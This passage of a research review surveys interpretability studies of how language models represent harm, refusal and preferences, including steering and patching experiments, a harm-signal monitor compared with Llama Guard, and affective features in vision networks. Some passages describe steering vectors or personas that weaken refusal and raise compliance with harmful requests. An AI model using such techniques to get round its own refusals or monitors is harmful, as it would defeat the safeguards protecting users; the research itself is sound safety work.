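Other work supports the separation without relying on this test. *HARC* (2026) compares the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and finds that they differ most in the late layers. *SafeDepth* (2026) trains harm probes at the last token of the input, where the probe at layer 16 ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one 94.6% of the time. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the activations at layer 20 indicated danger but the model still gave a harmful answer. The last token seems to contain information about both harm and the coming response. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* also reports that refusal appears across intermediate layers and at several important input tokens. The two positions are probably where harm and refusal are easiest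 to tell apart, rather than the only places where the network represents them.

The separation is useful for monitoring. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harm signal and tested it on prompts that had led Qwen2 to answer harmful requests. It classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model developers use to screen requests. The harm signal also stayed largely the same after fine-tuning that made models accept harmful requests.

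### When moral representations and refusal form

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines what a model's refusal depends on if the model can recognise harm and still answer. The study covered four open models: OLMo-3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. OLMo-3's developers also published copies of the model from different points in its training, so Reblitz-Richardson could trace when its moral representations and refusal direction formed.

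The moral texts came from three collections, which cover everyday actions, fables and commonsense ethics. A pair might contrast a moral text about a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist with a neutral one about a driver who waits for the lights to change. For each collection, Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the average activation for neutral texts from the average for moral ones, at layer 16 of OLMo-3's 32 layers. This gave three directions, which span a three-dimensional moral subspace containing every combination of them. Because the comparison is with neutral texts, the subspace may partly represent moral importance, regardless of whether something is good or bad.

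The subspace formed during pretraining. Its cosine similarity to its final pretrained form was 0.869 at step 1,000 and later rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning rotated it by about 40 degrees, reducing the similarity to 0.757, and preference training and reinforcement learning then hardly moved it. Yu and colleagues compared pairs of pretrained and instruction-trained models and similarly concluded that later training selectively changes moral structure that pretraining has already produced.

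The high similarity at step 1,000 may partly reflect vocabulary, since moral words were also what probes could detect first in OLMo-2.

The refusal direction, by contrast, only weakly resembles its precursor in the pretrained model. The refusal direction is the average activation for requests that the model refuses minus the average for those it answers, measured just before the reply. The precursor comes from the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests in the pretrained model. The cosine similarity between the two was only 0.155, though this is more than chance, since 95% of random directions matched to the activations' pattern of variation scored below 0.070. Noisy measurement cannot explain the low similarity, because estimates from separate halves of the requests agreed almost perfectly. The precursor also moved no closer to the refusal direction over 13 checkpoints late in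 pretraining.

Reblitz-Richardson contrasts 0.155 with the moral subspace's 0.999, but the 0.999 covers only pretraining. Across later training, the comparable figure for the moral subspace is 0.757, still much higher than 0.155. The directions also come from different positions in the text, the moral ones from words in ordinary sentences and the refusal one from a chat marker that probably had little meaning for the model before it learned to chat.

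*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in other models. The direction that separates true from false statements was nearly the same before and after post-training, but the refusal direction was not. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the pretrained model's refusal direction made the official chat version refuse only 8% of harmless requests, while adding the chat version's own direction made it refuse all of them. But adding the pretrained direction to a different version, which had received only supervised fine-tuning, made that version refuse 85% of harmless requests.

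### A narrow channel before the reply

A natural next step would be to measure how much of the refusal direction lies within the moral subspace. But the activations just before the reply vary in so few dimensions that this measurement is unreliable. Reblitz-Richardson estimates their number with the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the variance of the activations along one principal axis. If ten axes have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If one of those ten has a variance of 91 and the other nine have 1 each, the ratio is about 1.2. Just before the reply, the ratio was 14.7 in OLMo-3, 8.6 in Qwen, 10.2 in Llama and 12.8 in GPT-OSS, although each activation has thousands of dimensions. It was 2.6 to 9.4 times higher at the words of the request in the three models where Reblitz-Richardson measured both positions.

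In so narrow a channel, almost any direction overlaps with a three-dimensional subspace. A rough estimate of the share of a typical direction's length that lies inside the subspace is

√(3 / 14.7) ≈ 0.45

As a check, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of each of the three moral directions in OLMo-3 lay in the space spanned by the other two. The shares were 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions matched to the activations. The test therefore did not distinguish known moral directions from random ones, so it cannot show that refusal lacks moral content.

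Reblitz-Richardson considers it safer to compare the refusal direction with a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements, taking both from the position just before the reply. Their cosine similarity was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.32 in Qwen and 0.08 in Llama, below the 95th percentiles of the random baseline, which were 0.41, 0.42 and 0.51. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as active separation, at least in OLMo-3 and Llama. That seems too strong, since most unrelated directions would also fall below those thresholds. The result shows that the two directions are not nearly identical, but the test could miss a moderate relationship.

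There is also some sign that detecting harm and deciding to refuse are connected. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgement direction at one layer of OLMo-3, the model refused 74 of 100 harmful requests, up from 62, which geometry alone would not have predicted. Removing any of five random directions changed none of the model's decisions.

### What refusal draws on in OLMo-3

The main causal evidence comes from an interchange test, a form of activation patching that can copy just part of an activation. It uses pairs of requests with similar wording, such as one for help managing an employer's money honestly and one for help embezzling it. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request into the run on the other and measured how far the state before the reply moved along the refusal direction. A parallel test measured movement along the judgement direction. Copying only the part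 of the activations that lies in k moral dimensions then gives

R(k) = movement when only those k dimensions are copied / movement when everything is copied

These dimensions come from a moral space of up to 16 dimensions, which is broader than the three-dimensional one. If R(16) is 0.66, for example, those dimensions account for about two thirds of the effect.

| Moral dimensions copied | Share of the effect on judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
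|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral content thus continued to affect judgement, but after three dimensions it had no further effect on refusal. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, about as much as all 16 moral dimensions, while random directions had almost no effect. A simple formula fits the refusal column well:

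R_refusal(k) ≈ min(0.25, R_judgement(k))

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on the perception of harm and makes little use of the moral content that informs judgement.

The comparison with judgement is the more convincing part of this conclusion. The harm direction accounts for only a third of the effect on refusal, and about three quarters of the effect comes from outside the 16 moral dimensions. Much of what drives refusal is therefore still unidentified. It could include wording or topic, but also harm that one average direction misses. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions differ between risk categories, whereas refusal directions are more consistent, so a direction averaged over fraud, violence and poisons might capture little of what is distinctive about each.

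The sample is also small, with 23 pairs from the original experiment and 19 from a repeat that was inconclusive on its own. The moral part of the activations accounted for a share of the whole activations' effect that was 0.21 larger for judgement than for refusal, but the 95% interval ran from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be enough to resolve the question. Both experiments took their judgement figures from the same separate set of pairs, so differences between the examples might also explain part of the gap. Finally, the test measures movement along internal directions rather than actual refusals. In a separate test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of requests even at the highest level of harmful intent.

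### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

Llama is an exception to this pattern, because its refusal seems to draw on much the same broad moral content as its judgement. At layer 12 of 32, the moral dimensions accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while harm alone accounted for 0.59 of the effect on refusal. At the same layer in OLMo-3, the shares were 0.43 and 0.53, a much smaller gap than at layer 16. What refusal appears to depend on can therefore change with the layer at which researchers intervene.

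Llama also seems to settle whether to refuse at an earlier layer than OLMo-3. Reblitz-Richardson found that replacing harmful content with harmless content at layers 8, 12 or 14 reduced Llama's tendency to refuse, but doing so at layer 16 had no consistent effect. In OLMo-3, the replacement still had a clear effect at layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson first compared the models at layer 16, which suggested that Llama's refusals could be strengthened but not undone, but withdrew that interpretation after repeating the comparison at layer 12. Llama's decision may not be fully settled by layer 16, because adding harmful content there still increased its tendency to refuse.

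In Qwen, the 16 moral dimensions accounted for 0.54 of the effect on refusal, compared with 0.38 for harm alone, which suggests that refusal uses more than a single harm direction. But with 19 pairs, the test could not establish whether refusal uses less moral content than judgement does.

Reblitz-Richardson has only correlational evidence about what refusal depends on in GPT-OSS. At the end of the request, the refusal and harm directions had a cosine similarity of 0.977, but this comparison is nearly circular because the directions came from overlapping sets of examples. Within the model's written reasoning, the refusal direction had a similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the direction for moral content unrelated to harm.

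The model's reasoning could also change its decision. When it reasoned that a harmless request was harmful, it refused in all seven cases. When it reasoned that a prohibited request was acceptable, it complied in six of ten cases, and in five of ten when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test. These samples are tiny, but they show that recognising harm in a request doesn't always determine the response. The decision can depend on a new assessment made in the written reasoning as well as on the original one.

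### How late is the decision?

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied how harm detection and refusal relate in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and major Indian languages. Models like this often refuse a request in English but answer it in another language. Yet the harm directions for different languages were very similar at layer 11, with cosine similarities of about 0.95 among the Indian languages and 0.90 between them and English. The model apparently detected harm in all of them but did not refuse consistently.

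Adding the harm direction at layer 5 to every generated token made the model refuse 87% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. The rate was 93% at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. At layer 10, adding a random direction of the same length made the model refuse only about 13% of these requests, and adding the harm direction made it refuse just 4% of harmless ones. These controls make the steering results more convincing than those from Llama. The drop after layer 10 suggests that the decision largely forms in the middle of the network.

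The words of the refusal seem to come later. The difference in activations between refusing and complying grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, and was almost perpendicular to the harm direction throughout. Some of this growth probably reflects the larger size of late activations, and the two directions may be nearly perpendicular partly because they come from different positions. But another method, which estimated each component's contribution to the refusal words, also identified layer 18. A partial repeat on Qwen3-30B again found that a late component promoted those words.

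"Late" therefore has more than one meaning. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction appears late in the text and forms late in training, but Reblitz-Richardson measured it halfway through the layers. If the interchange result is right, refusal there uses only a small part of an evaluative representation formed earlier. This supports the confined view's claim that evaluation and response are separate, but not its claim that evaluation begins only near the decision. A network that recognises harm and answers anyway has evaluated the request before choosing its response, or at least separately from that choice.

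These findings support the distributed view less than they seem to. Most of these studies measured harm in the middle layers, after the model had read the whole request. Mohammad's *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports that the harm signal at the last token rises steadily with depth, with surface form appearing early and intent becoming clear later. Sarvam's response to steering at layer 5 doesn't show that it normally detects harm there, because the added vector stays in the residual stream, where layer 11 can use it. To show that early evaluation affects refusal, researchers would have to weaken the harm signal in the first third of a network, check that later layers still represent what the user asked for, and find that the decision changes.

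## Where does a language model represent its own preferences?

Models choose between tasks as well as whether to refuse them. Given two harmless tasks, a model may reliably complete one and ignore the other. For example, it might nearly always pick a maths problem over a request to reformat a table. A probe could predict these choices just by detecting equations. It would then be detecting a property of the task rather than the model's preference, and with its sign reversed it would work equally well on a model that nearly always avoided maths.

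The three conditions that Gilg and colleagues set for an evaluative representation help to exclude a probe that only detects equations. Such a probe should fail on topics absent from its training data, and its score should stay the same when an instruction makes the model dislike maths. The third condition, causal control of choice, is not enough alone, because steering a model that likes maths with an equation detector could make a task more attractive by making it seem more mathematical.

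### Utilities from pairwise choices

Gilg and colleagues used 6,000 tasks, including real questions to chatbots, competition maths and harmful requests. They offered them in pairs to two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, and fitted a utility μ to each task from the choices. In its simplest form, the statistical model behind such utilities is

P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

The function Φ is the inverse of the z used in signal detection theory. Two tasks with equal utilities therefore each win half the time, and a task whose utility is 1 higher than the other's wins about 84% of the time.

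The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the residual stream. The prompt contained only that task, so the model had no alternative to compare it with. They took the activations from the chat markers just after the task, when the model was about to respond.

On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. On topics the researchers had left out of training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. A similar probe on a separate text encoder, which summarises a text's content as a vector, did worse, especially on the left-out topics. A probe that only detected equations would not transfer this well. But tasks on different topics can share descriptive features, such as being harmful or vague, so the probe could still be detecting those more general features rather than preferences.

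The probe also scored true statements higher than false ones, although its training had nothing to do with truth. The two averages were 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes a dominant direction that encodes both how good something is and whether the model agrees with a claim. The probe's weights, which Gilg and colleagues call the "preference vector", may therefore measure approval in a broad sense that includes liking a task.

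### When the preference changes but the task does not

Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to change a model's preferences. On tasks about the topic, changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. Harder versions of the test make it less likely that the probe only responds to "adore" and "cheese" appearing in the same prompt. In one, the prompt might declare a love of cheese and a dislike of maths, and the task would be a maths problem about cheese. The correlation was still 0.88. In another, two ten-sentence biographies differed only in whether one sentence expressed interest in a subject or dislike of it. When the researchers compared the two versions in Gemma, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases.

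However, the instruction is still part of the text, so the model could be representing what a described character would like, much as the film critic knows what audiences will love. A third-person control would help test this. If the score for cheese tasks rose just as much after "My brother adores cheese", the probe would be tracking the tastes of whoever the text is about.

A more demanding test gave the model an evil persona that takes pleasure in cruelty. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, supplied a response that fulfilled each request, and applied the probe at the end of the response. Gemma's scores were 4.52 lower for harmful requests than for harmless ones by default, but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. With the text encoder, the difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not reverse.

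This is good evidence that the probe in Gemma tracks more than harmful content. But the harm scores reversed only in Gemma, and only after a response had fulfilled the request. At the end of the user's request, the difference shrank towards zero in both models but did not reverse.

A model's "own" preferences may belong to the character it is currently playing, and different characters may represent their preferences differently. The evil persona's utilities correlated with the default assistant's at −0.15, yet the probe trained on the default assistant predicted them with a correlation of 0.24, so the two characters evidently share part of a representation. When Gilg and colleagues instead fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the default probe barely predicted its preferences.

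Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, avoid the problem of the instruction by keeping every visible word the same, so that only the internal state differs, as with Li's macaques. They steered a model with a positive or negative activation pattern to associate that valence with one of two meaningless "zones", then switched the steering off and let the model choose between the zones. The valence shifted the model's choice even when the conditions differed only in the stored vectors that attention retrieves from earlier tokens. The shift grew with the strength of the steering, was nearly absent in a model that had only learned to predict text, and emerged during preference training. Since the researchers imposed the valence, the experiment shows that a model can act on such a state, but not how often one arises in ordinary use.

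### Steering the choice

To test whether the preference vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracted it from those on the other's. At layer 23 of Gemma's 62, with a strength of 6% of the activations' average size, the model chose the boosted task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1% of the time. Random directions had no such effect. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, but an effect this large doesn't depend on the exact limit.

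Steering only one task had about half the effect of steering both. When both tasks were harmless, it worked mainly by making the steered task less attractive, perhaps because the model already valued most harmless tasks highly.

An earlier version of the experiment shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points. It used a vector from layer 31, near the depth where probes predict preferences best, at a strength of 3%. It also used only pairs on which the model was undecided, which should have been easier to influence. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference, since steering worked mainly in layers 17 to 26 in the later experiments.

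In Qwen, steering failed at all six layers tested, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. The largest swing in the probability of a choice was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. That test used only ten pairs of tasks, but *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar result. In its experiments, an agent moved through a grid world described in text, and editing representations that probes could easily read had comparatively little effect on the actions the agent preferred.

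*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations for two classes, such as true and false statements. If behaviour responds only to movement along Δμ, a probe direction w should have roughly this effect compared with steering along Δμ itself:

relative effect ≈ relative strength × cos(w, Δμ)

The best probe directions had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ. Researchers could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along them as along Δμ before side effects reached the same level. Multiplying these figures gives about a third to two thirds of the effect of Δμ. If this range carries over to preferences, the mismatch between the probe directions and Δμ is too small to explain a fifteenfold difference between Gemma and Qwen. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the cause may be Qwen's design, which sends each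 token through only some of the network's components.

Gemma can also choose without the preference vector. Removing that direction from every token changed only 1 to 2% of its choices, while removing random directions changed about 4 to 25%. This is odd because Gemma's activations have 5,376 dimensions, so a random direction accounts on average for only 1/5,376 of an activation's squared length. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the computation of a choice is spread over many directions. The vector can control choices, but it is unclear how much Gemma normally relies on it.

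### From preference to choice across Gemma's layers

The experiments on Gemma locate the preference signal and the choice at different depths and positions.

| Finding | Position in the text | Layers, out of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe predicts utilities moderately well (r ≈ 0.6) | End of a single request | 2 |
| Steering strongly changes choices | Words describing the tasks | 17–26, peak at 23 |
| Copying activations reverses choices | End of a prompt offering two tasks | 25–34, mostly 28–34 |
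| Probe predicts utilities best | End of a single request | 26–35, peak at 32 |

The result at layer 2 may reflect little more than topic, since fraud and fiction use different words. Probe directions from the early layers are also nearly perpendicular to those from layer 26 onwards, even though both sets of probes predict the same utilities.

Gilg and colleagues tested where Gemma's choice between two tasks becomes available. They showed it the same two tasks in opposite orders and copied the activation at the end of the user's turn from one run into the other. Copying in layers 28 to 34 reversed more than half of the choices. From layer 35 on, copying had almost no effect, so the choice no longer depended on that activation, although a probe could still read the preference from it.

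In a smaller test that copied the activation at all layers, 84% of choices reversed. When the researchers replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, 31% still reversed. Part of the copied activation must therefore have represented a decision, something like "the second one", whatever the second task was, rather than how good either task is.

### Claude's preferences among activities

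Sofroniew and colleagues studied preference using their emotion vectors. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which activity it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities, and compared the logits for the answers "A" and "B". They converted the results into Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rate players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583.

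In separate prompts, the researchers asked how the model would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors on the words describing it. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the activities' Elo ratings at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. The researchers then steered the model's middle layers with emotion vectors for half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons with some alternative would win about 77% of them after "blissful" steering and about 15% after "hostile" steering. Across 35 emotions, a vector's correlation with preference predicted its steering effect (r = 0.85).

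Much of the correlation may come from the content of the activities, since anyone would describe fraud as hostile. Asking how the model would feel about an activity may also prompt it to evaluate the words that follow. The "blissful" vector's activation did not always match the model's preferences. Doing boring work activated the vector as strongly as writing Python code did, but was rated 430 points lower. The highest-rated activity, openly admitting uncertainty, hardly activated it.

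Steering is better evidence of an influence on choice, but it may have changed what the model thought the activity was. At a strength of 0.3, the "blissful" vector led Claude to call defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity", which still identified the activity correctly. At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, Claude described brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model losing track of what it was choosing.

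### Liking a task and expecting to succeed at it

The value axis of Jiang and colleagues measures something like expected success, which differs from preference because people can be sure of succeeding at a chore they dislike. To construct it, they used 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user replies +1 or −1. In the first paragraph written after the assistant had discovered the rule, they averaged Qwen3-8B's activations over the words after the dash and subtracted the average over the words before it. The resulting direction changes sharply after layer 13 of 36, and the main experiments use layer 21.

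On competition maths problems, activations lay further along this axis when the model affirmed that its answer was correct, and dropped just before it changed course with a phrase such as "Wait". The model changed course less often when steered towards high value and more often when steered towards low value.

Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 versions of the model, each to pick one particular word from short lists. The versions picked their trained word 88% of the time, up from 27%, but their activations along the axis changed far less. When the researchers placed each option in the model's answer, the trained word had the highest value in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. In the user's list, before any answer, that figure rose only from 19.3% to 20.2% in the ten versions they checked. Raising a word's value in the user's list also didn't make the original model choose it more often. Activation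 along the axis seems to reflect the model's confidence in what it is already doing. Versions told to use their trained word in variable names wrote code with fewer explanatory comments, as the model did when steered towards high value.

A second axis in the same study behaves more like a preference. It comes from comparing paragraphs written after the first +1 with the paragraph that earned it. Steering along this axis on a word in the user's list made the model choose that word 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the axis encodes how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn the user's approval. Expecting approval is not quite the same as liking, since a model could expect approval for a task it would rather avoid.

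Success and pleasantness may share part of a representation. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models trained by reward in a maze designed to have no emotional associations. The direction for punished paths aligned with negative emotion concepts, and steering the models along it led them to report negative states. The paper interprets the axis as an estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals.

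Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report "value neurons" in much earlier layers. A neuron here is a single coordinate of the activation vector. The researchers trained a small network to predict whether a model's answer would be correct before the model had written any of it. In layers 2 to 4, the network needed fewer than 1% of the coordinates. "Dopamine neurons" instead predict how a step of reasoning changes the expected chance of success V:

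δ = γV(after the step) − V(before the step)

The factor γ can discount later rewards. With γ = 1, a step that raises the chance of a correct answer from 30% to 80% gives δ = 0.5. The names come from brain cells with similar roles, but neither definition involves liking, so an easy question has a high value even for a model that would prefer a different task.

In another model, zeroing the top 1% of value neurons in one layer at a time, from layer 2 to layer 5, reduced accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Zeroing random coordinates had almost no effect. The model may use an early estimate of success, or its reasoning may depend on the value neurons for other purposes. Xu and colleagues caution that these neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations. The value neurons predicted success only moderately well. Across four models and two tests,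 they ranked a question the model would answer correctly above one it would get wrong 67% of the time. Question length alone achieved 62%, so these early neurons may largely reflect how hard a question looks.

### Is a preference on the words of an option perception or decision?

The preference vector seems to belong between perception and decision. It depends on the character the model is playing as well as on the task, so it does more than describe the task. Gemma also has it when given only one task, so it doesn't require a choice. Steering the tasks' words works at about 27 to 42% of the network's depth, while the choice becomes available at the end of the prompt at about 40 to 55%. The later range partly reflects the need to compare two tasks, but the order is what one would expect if the model evaluated each task before choosing.

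A single request still requires a decision about how to respond, so the probe may partly measure readiness to comply. Adding the preference vector to every token raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. The vector might also mark a task as the thing to write about next, without representing any evaluation of it, and Gilg and colleagues acknowledge they haven't ruled out every explanation of this kind. Asking the model which task it would rather avoid would distinguish liking from prominence. Boosting a task with the vector should make the model name it less often if the vector represents liking, and more often if the vector only makes the task more prominent.

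One experiment suggests that the vector may also affect how the model interprets what it reads. Gilg and colleagues took long business requests that contained an ethical problem, such as a tip about an unannounced acquisition, and replaced the problem with a routine detail. Gemma raised an ethical concern in 49% of cases when they subtracted the vector from the routine passage, compared with 2% when they subtracted it from a neutral passage of similar length elsewhere. The model may have represented the innocent detail as wrongdoing, or it may have represented the detail correctly, evaluated it negatively, and produced a reason for objecting.

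## Do vision networks carry affective features in their early layers?

A network trained to name the objects in photographs can't pick up valence from text, as a language model can. If its early layers separate pleasant pictures from unpleasant ones, they must do so from the pictures alone. Neuroscientists disagree about where the brain's visual cortex gets its information about emotion, so they are particularly interested in these networks.

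### Where the visual cortex gets its emotional information

The visual cortex responds more strongly to pleasant and unpleasant scenes than to neutral ones. According to the reentry hypothesis, regions such as the amygdala detect that a scene is emotionally significant and send signals back to the visual cortex, which then processes the scene more thoroughly. Another hypothesis is that the visual cortex can detect emotional significance by itself. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* that the two hypotheses are compatible. For example, the visual cortex might make a first estimate, which feedback then strengthens.

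Some of the evidence for feedback comes from brain imaging. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which patterns of activity in the visual cortex distinguished emotional pictures from neutral ones, and did so more accurately when there was a stronger connection from emotion-related regions to the ventral visual cortex, which handles object recognition. The timing of visual processing is also consistent with feedback. *Decoding the temporal dynamics of affective scene processing* (Bo, Cui and colleagues, 2022) found that the visual cortex began to process emotional scenes after about 100 milliseconds, but that patterns specific to their emotional content emerged only after 200 to 300 milliseconds. Early vision, as Raftopoulos defines it, is over by then. The delay doesn't prove that the information came from the amygdala, because the visual areas may need that long to recognise what the scene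 shows.

In *Visual cortical contributions to emotional imagery*, people read about a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant event and then imagined taking part in it. Activity patterns in their visual cortex distinguished pleasant from neutral events better than chance, although the overall level of activity did not depend on valence. Since there was no picture to supply this information, it must have reached the visual cortex from other regions, which makes feedback harder to deny here than in experiments that use pictures. But by Firestone and Scholl's argument about descending pathways, this feedback need not affect what people see.

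The best evidence that the cortex can do without feedback comes from conditioning. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which animals and people repeatedly saw simple patterns, such as tilted lines, paired with an emotionally important outcome. Afterwards the patterns evoked different responses at an early stage of sensory processing, so experience had apparently changed how the visual system itself handled them.

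A few timing results also favour the visual system, but they are less secure. Liu and Ioannides (2010), in *Emotion Separation Is Completed Early and It Depends on Visual Field Presentation*, recorded magnetic fields from the brains of seven men as they looked at happy, fearful and neutral faces. When the faces appeared in the centre of the screen, a visual region in the right temporal lobe separated the expressions after 35 to 48 milliseconds, and the right amygdala did so after 57 to 64. When the faces appeared off to one side, the amygdala on that side separated them first. The sample was very small, and these times are hard to reconcile with the 100 milliseconds that Bo and colleagues measured for scenes. The amygdala may also receive visual information by a faster route than the one through the cortex. Lobel, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding neural representations of affective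 scenes in the low-road pathway*, set out to test a proposed shortcut through the midbrain and thalamus.

Abdel-Ghaffar, Huth and colleagues (2024), in *Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images*, mapped where the visual system responds to emotional content. Six people looked at 1,620 photographs over six two-hour sessions in a scanner. The researchers then tried to predict the activity of each small piece of cortex from labels for what a picture showed and how pleasant and arousing the viewer found it. These labels predicted activity less well than a model based only on edges and contrast in the early visual areas, V1 to V4, but better in later areas. Adding the labels for pleasantness and arousal to those for content improved the predictions for the group as a whole and for four of the six people. Brain scans of this kind are too slow to show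 whether the higher areas computed the emotional information or received it. The results do suggest that edges and contrast matter more than emotional content in the early areas, as the confined view would predict for the early layers of a network.

All these studies concern the emotional content of the picture or story, not the viewer's own state. *Opposing influences of affective state valence on visual cortical encoding* reports an experiment that put people in a positive, neutral or negative mood and showed them a face surrounded by a picture of a place, which they were to ignore. When people were in a positive mood, a brain area that specialises in places responded more strongly to new places, and when they were in a negative mood, it responded less strongly. This is the right kind of influence for cognitive penetration, since the mood varied independently of the picture. However, the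 researchers interpret it as a change in how much of the visual field people take in, and a wider spread of attention is one of the effects that Firestone and Scholl exclude.

### Emotion-selective filters in networks that recognise objects

An ordinary convolutional network has no amygdala and no feedback connections, so if it develops emotional features, feedback cannot be necessary for them. Liu and colleagues looked for such features in VGG-16, the object-recognition network that Leem and colleagues later conditioned with striped patches. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three others, and had learned to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 kinds of object.

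They used two collections of photographs that people had rated for valence, the International Affective Picture System (IAPS) and the Nencki Affective Picture System (NAPS). After they removed ambiguous pictures, 1,027 remained in IAPS and 1,110 in NAPS, each classed as pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. They converted all of them to greyscale so that colour could not explain the results. For every filter in the network, they averaged its feature map over the whole picture, which gave one number per filter and picture. They then calculated how well this number separated one class from the other two. For unpleasant pictures, the formula is

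d′(unpleasant) = [x̄ᵤ − (x̄ₚ + x̄ₙ)/2] / √[(σₚ² + σₙ² + σᵤ²)/2]

where x̄ is the filter's average response to a class and σ² the variance of its responses. Suppose a filter averages 12 for unpleasant pictures and 10 for the others, with a standard deviation of 4 in each class. Its d′ for unpleasant pictures is then 2/4.9, or about 0.41. The largest of a filter's three d′ values is its selectivity index, and the class that produces it is the filter's preferred emotion.

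By this definition every filter prefers some emotion, however slightly. Liu and colleagues therefore discarded the 20% of filters with the lowest selectivity and kept only those that preferred the same emotion in both collections. This is still a lenient standard. If a filter's results in the two collections were independent and the three emotions were equally common, it would pass with a probability of about 0.8 × 0.8 × ⅓, or 21%. We should therefore expect some selective filters in every layer, as they found, and the important result is how many there are.

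Every layer had more emotion-selective filters than chance would produce, and the excess grew with depth. Selectivity also became stronger in deeper layers. To illustrate this, the researchers took three filters from each of layers 3, 6 and 13 and looked at the 100 pictures that activated each filter most. In layers 6 and 13, the pictures matched the filter's preferred emotion well. In layer 3, the filter for pleasant pictures responded mostly to pleasant ones, but the neutral and unpleasant filters showed no clear pattern. The results were similar in AlexNet, a simpler network.

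The same analysis of an untrained VGG-16, with random weights, further weakens the evidence for affective features in the early filters. The untrained network's selectivity was low throughout and did not grow with depth, and the trained network's filters were clearly more selective only from about layer 5 onwards. In the first four layers, roughly the early third, training to recognise objects had made little difference. Random filters respond to contrast, edges and brightness, so if unpleasant pictures in both collections tend to be darker or more cluttered, some random filters will respond more strongly to them in both. The trained network's early filters may only be responding to the same low-level differences.

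Liu and colleagues tried to exclude such simple differences. They summarised the coarse layout of each picture with an algorithm called GIST, and found that a classifier could not identify the emotion classes from these summaries. This rules out the differences that GIST captures, but not differences in other simple properties. They also report that filters responded more strongly to emotion than to the kind of object shown, but they consider this result preliminary because there were few pictures of each kind. They could not exclude the influence of faces, or of whether the picture showed something alive.

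### What the lesions show

To test whether the selective filters affect how the network classifies pictures, Liu and colleagues replaced its last layer with a new one that had two outputs, such as "unpleasant" and "not unpleasant", and trained only that layer. They then either set the selective filters in one layer to zero, which they call a lesion, or multiplied the filters' output to imitate attention. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 if the network finds every unpleasant picture without false alarms and 0 if it finds none. The table gives the largest changes they found in any layer.

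| Pictures | Emotion to recognise | Original score | With filters amplified | With filters removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Pleasant | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| IAPS | Neutral | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| IAPS | Unpleasant | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| NAPS | Pleasant | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| NAPS | Neutral | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| NAPS | Unpleasant | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

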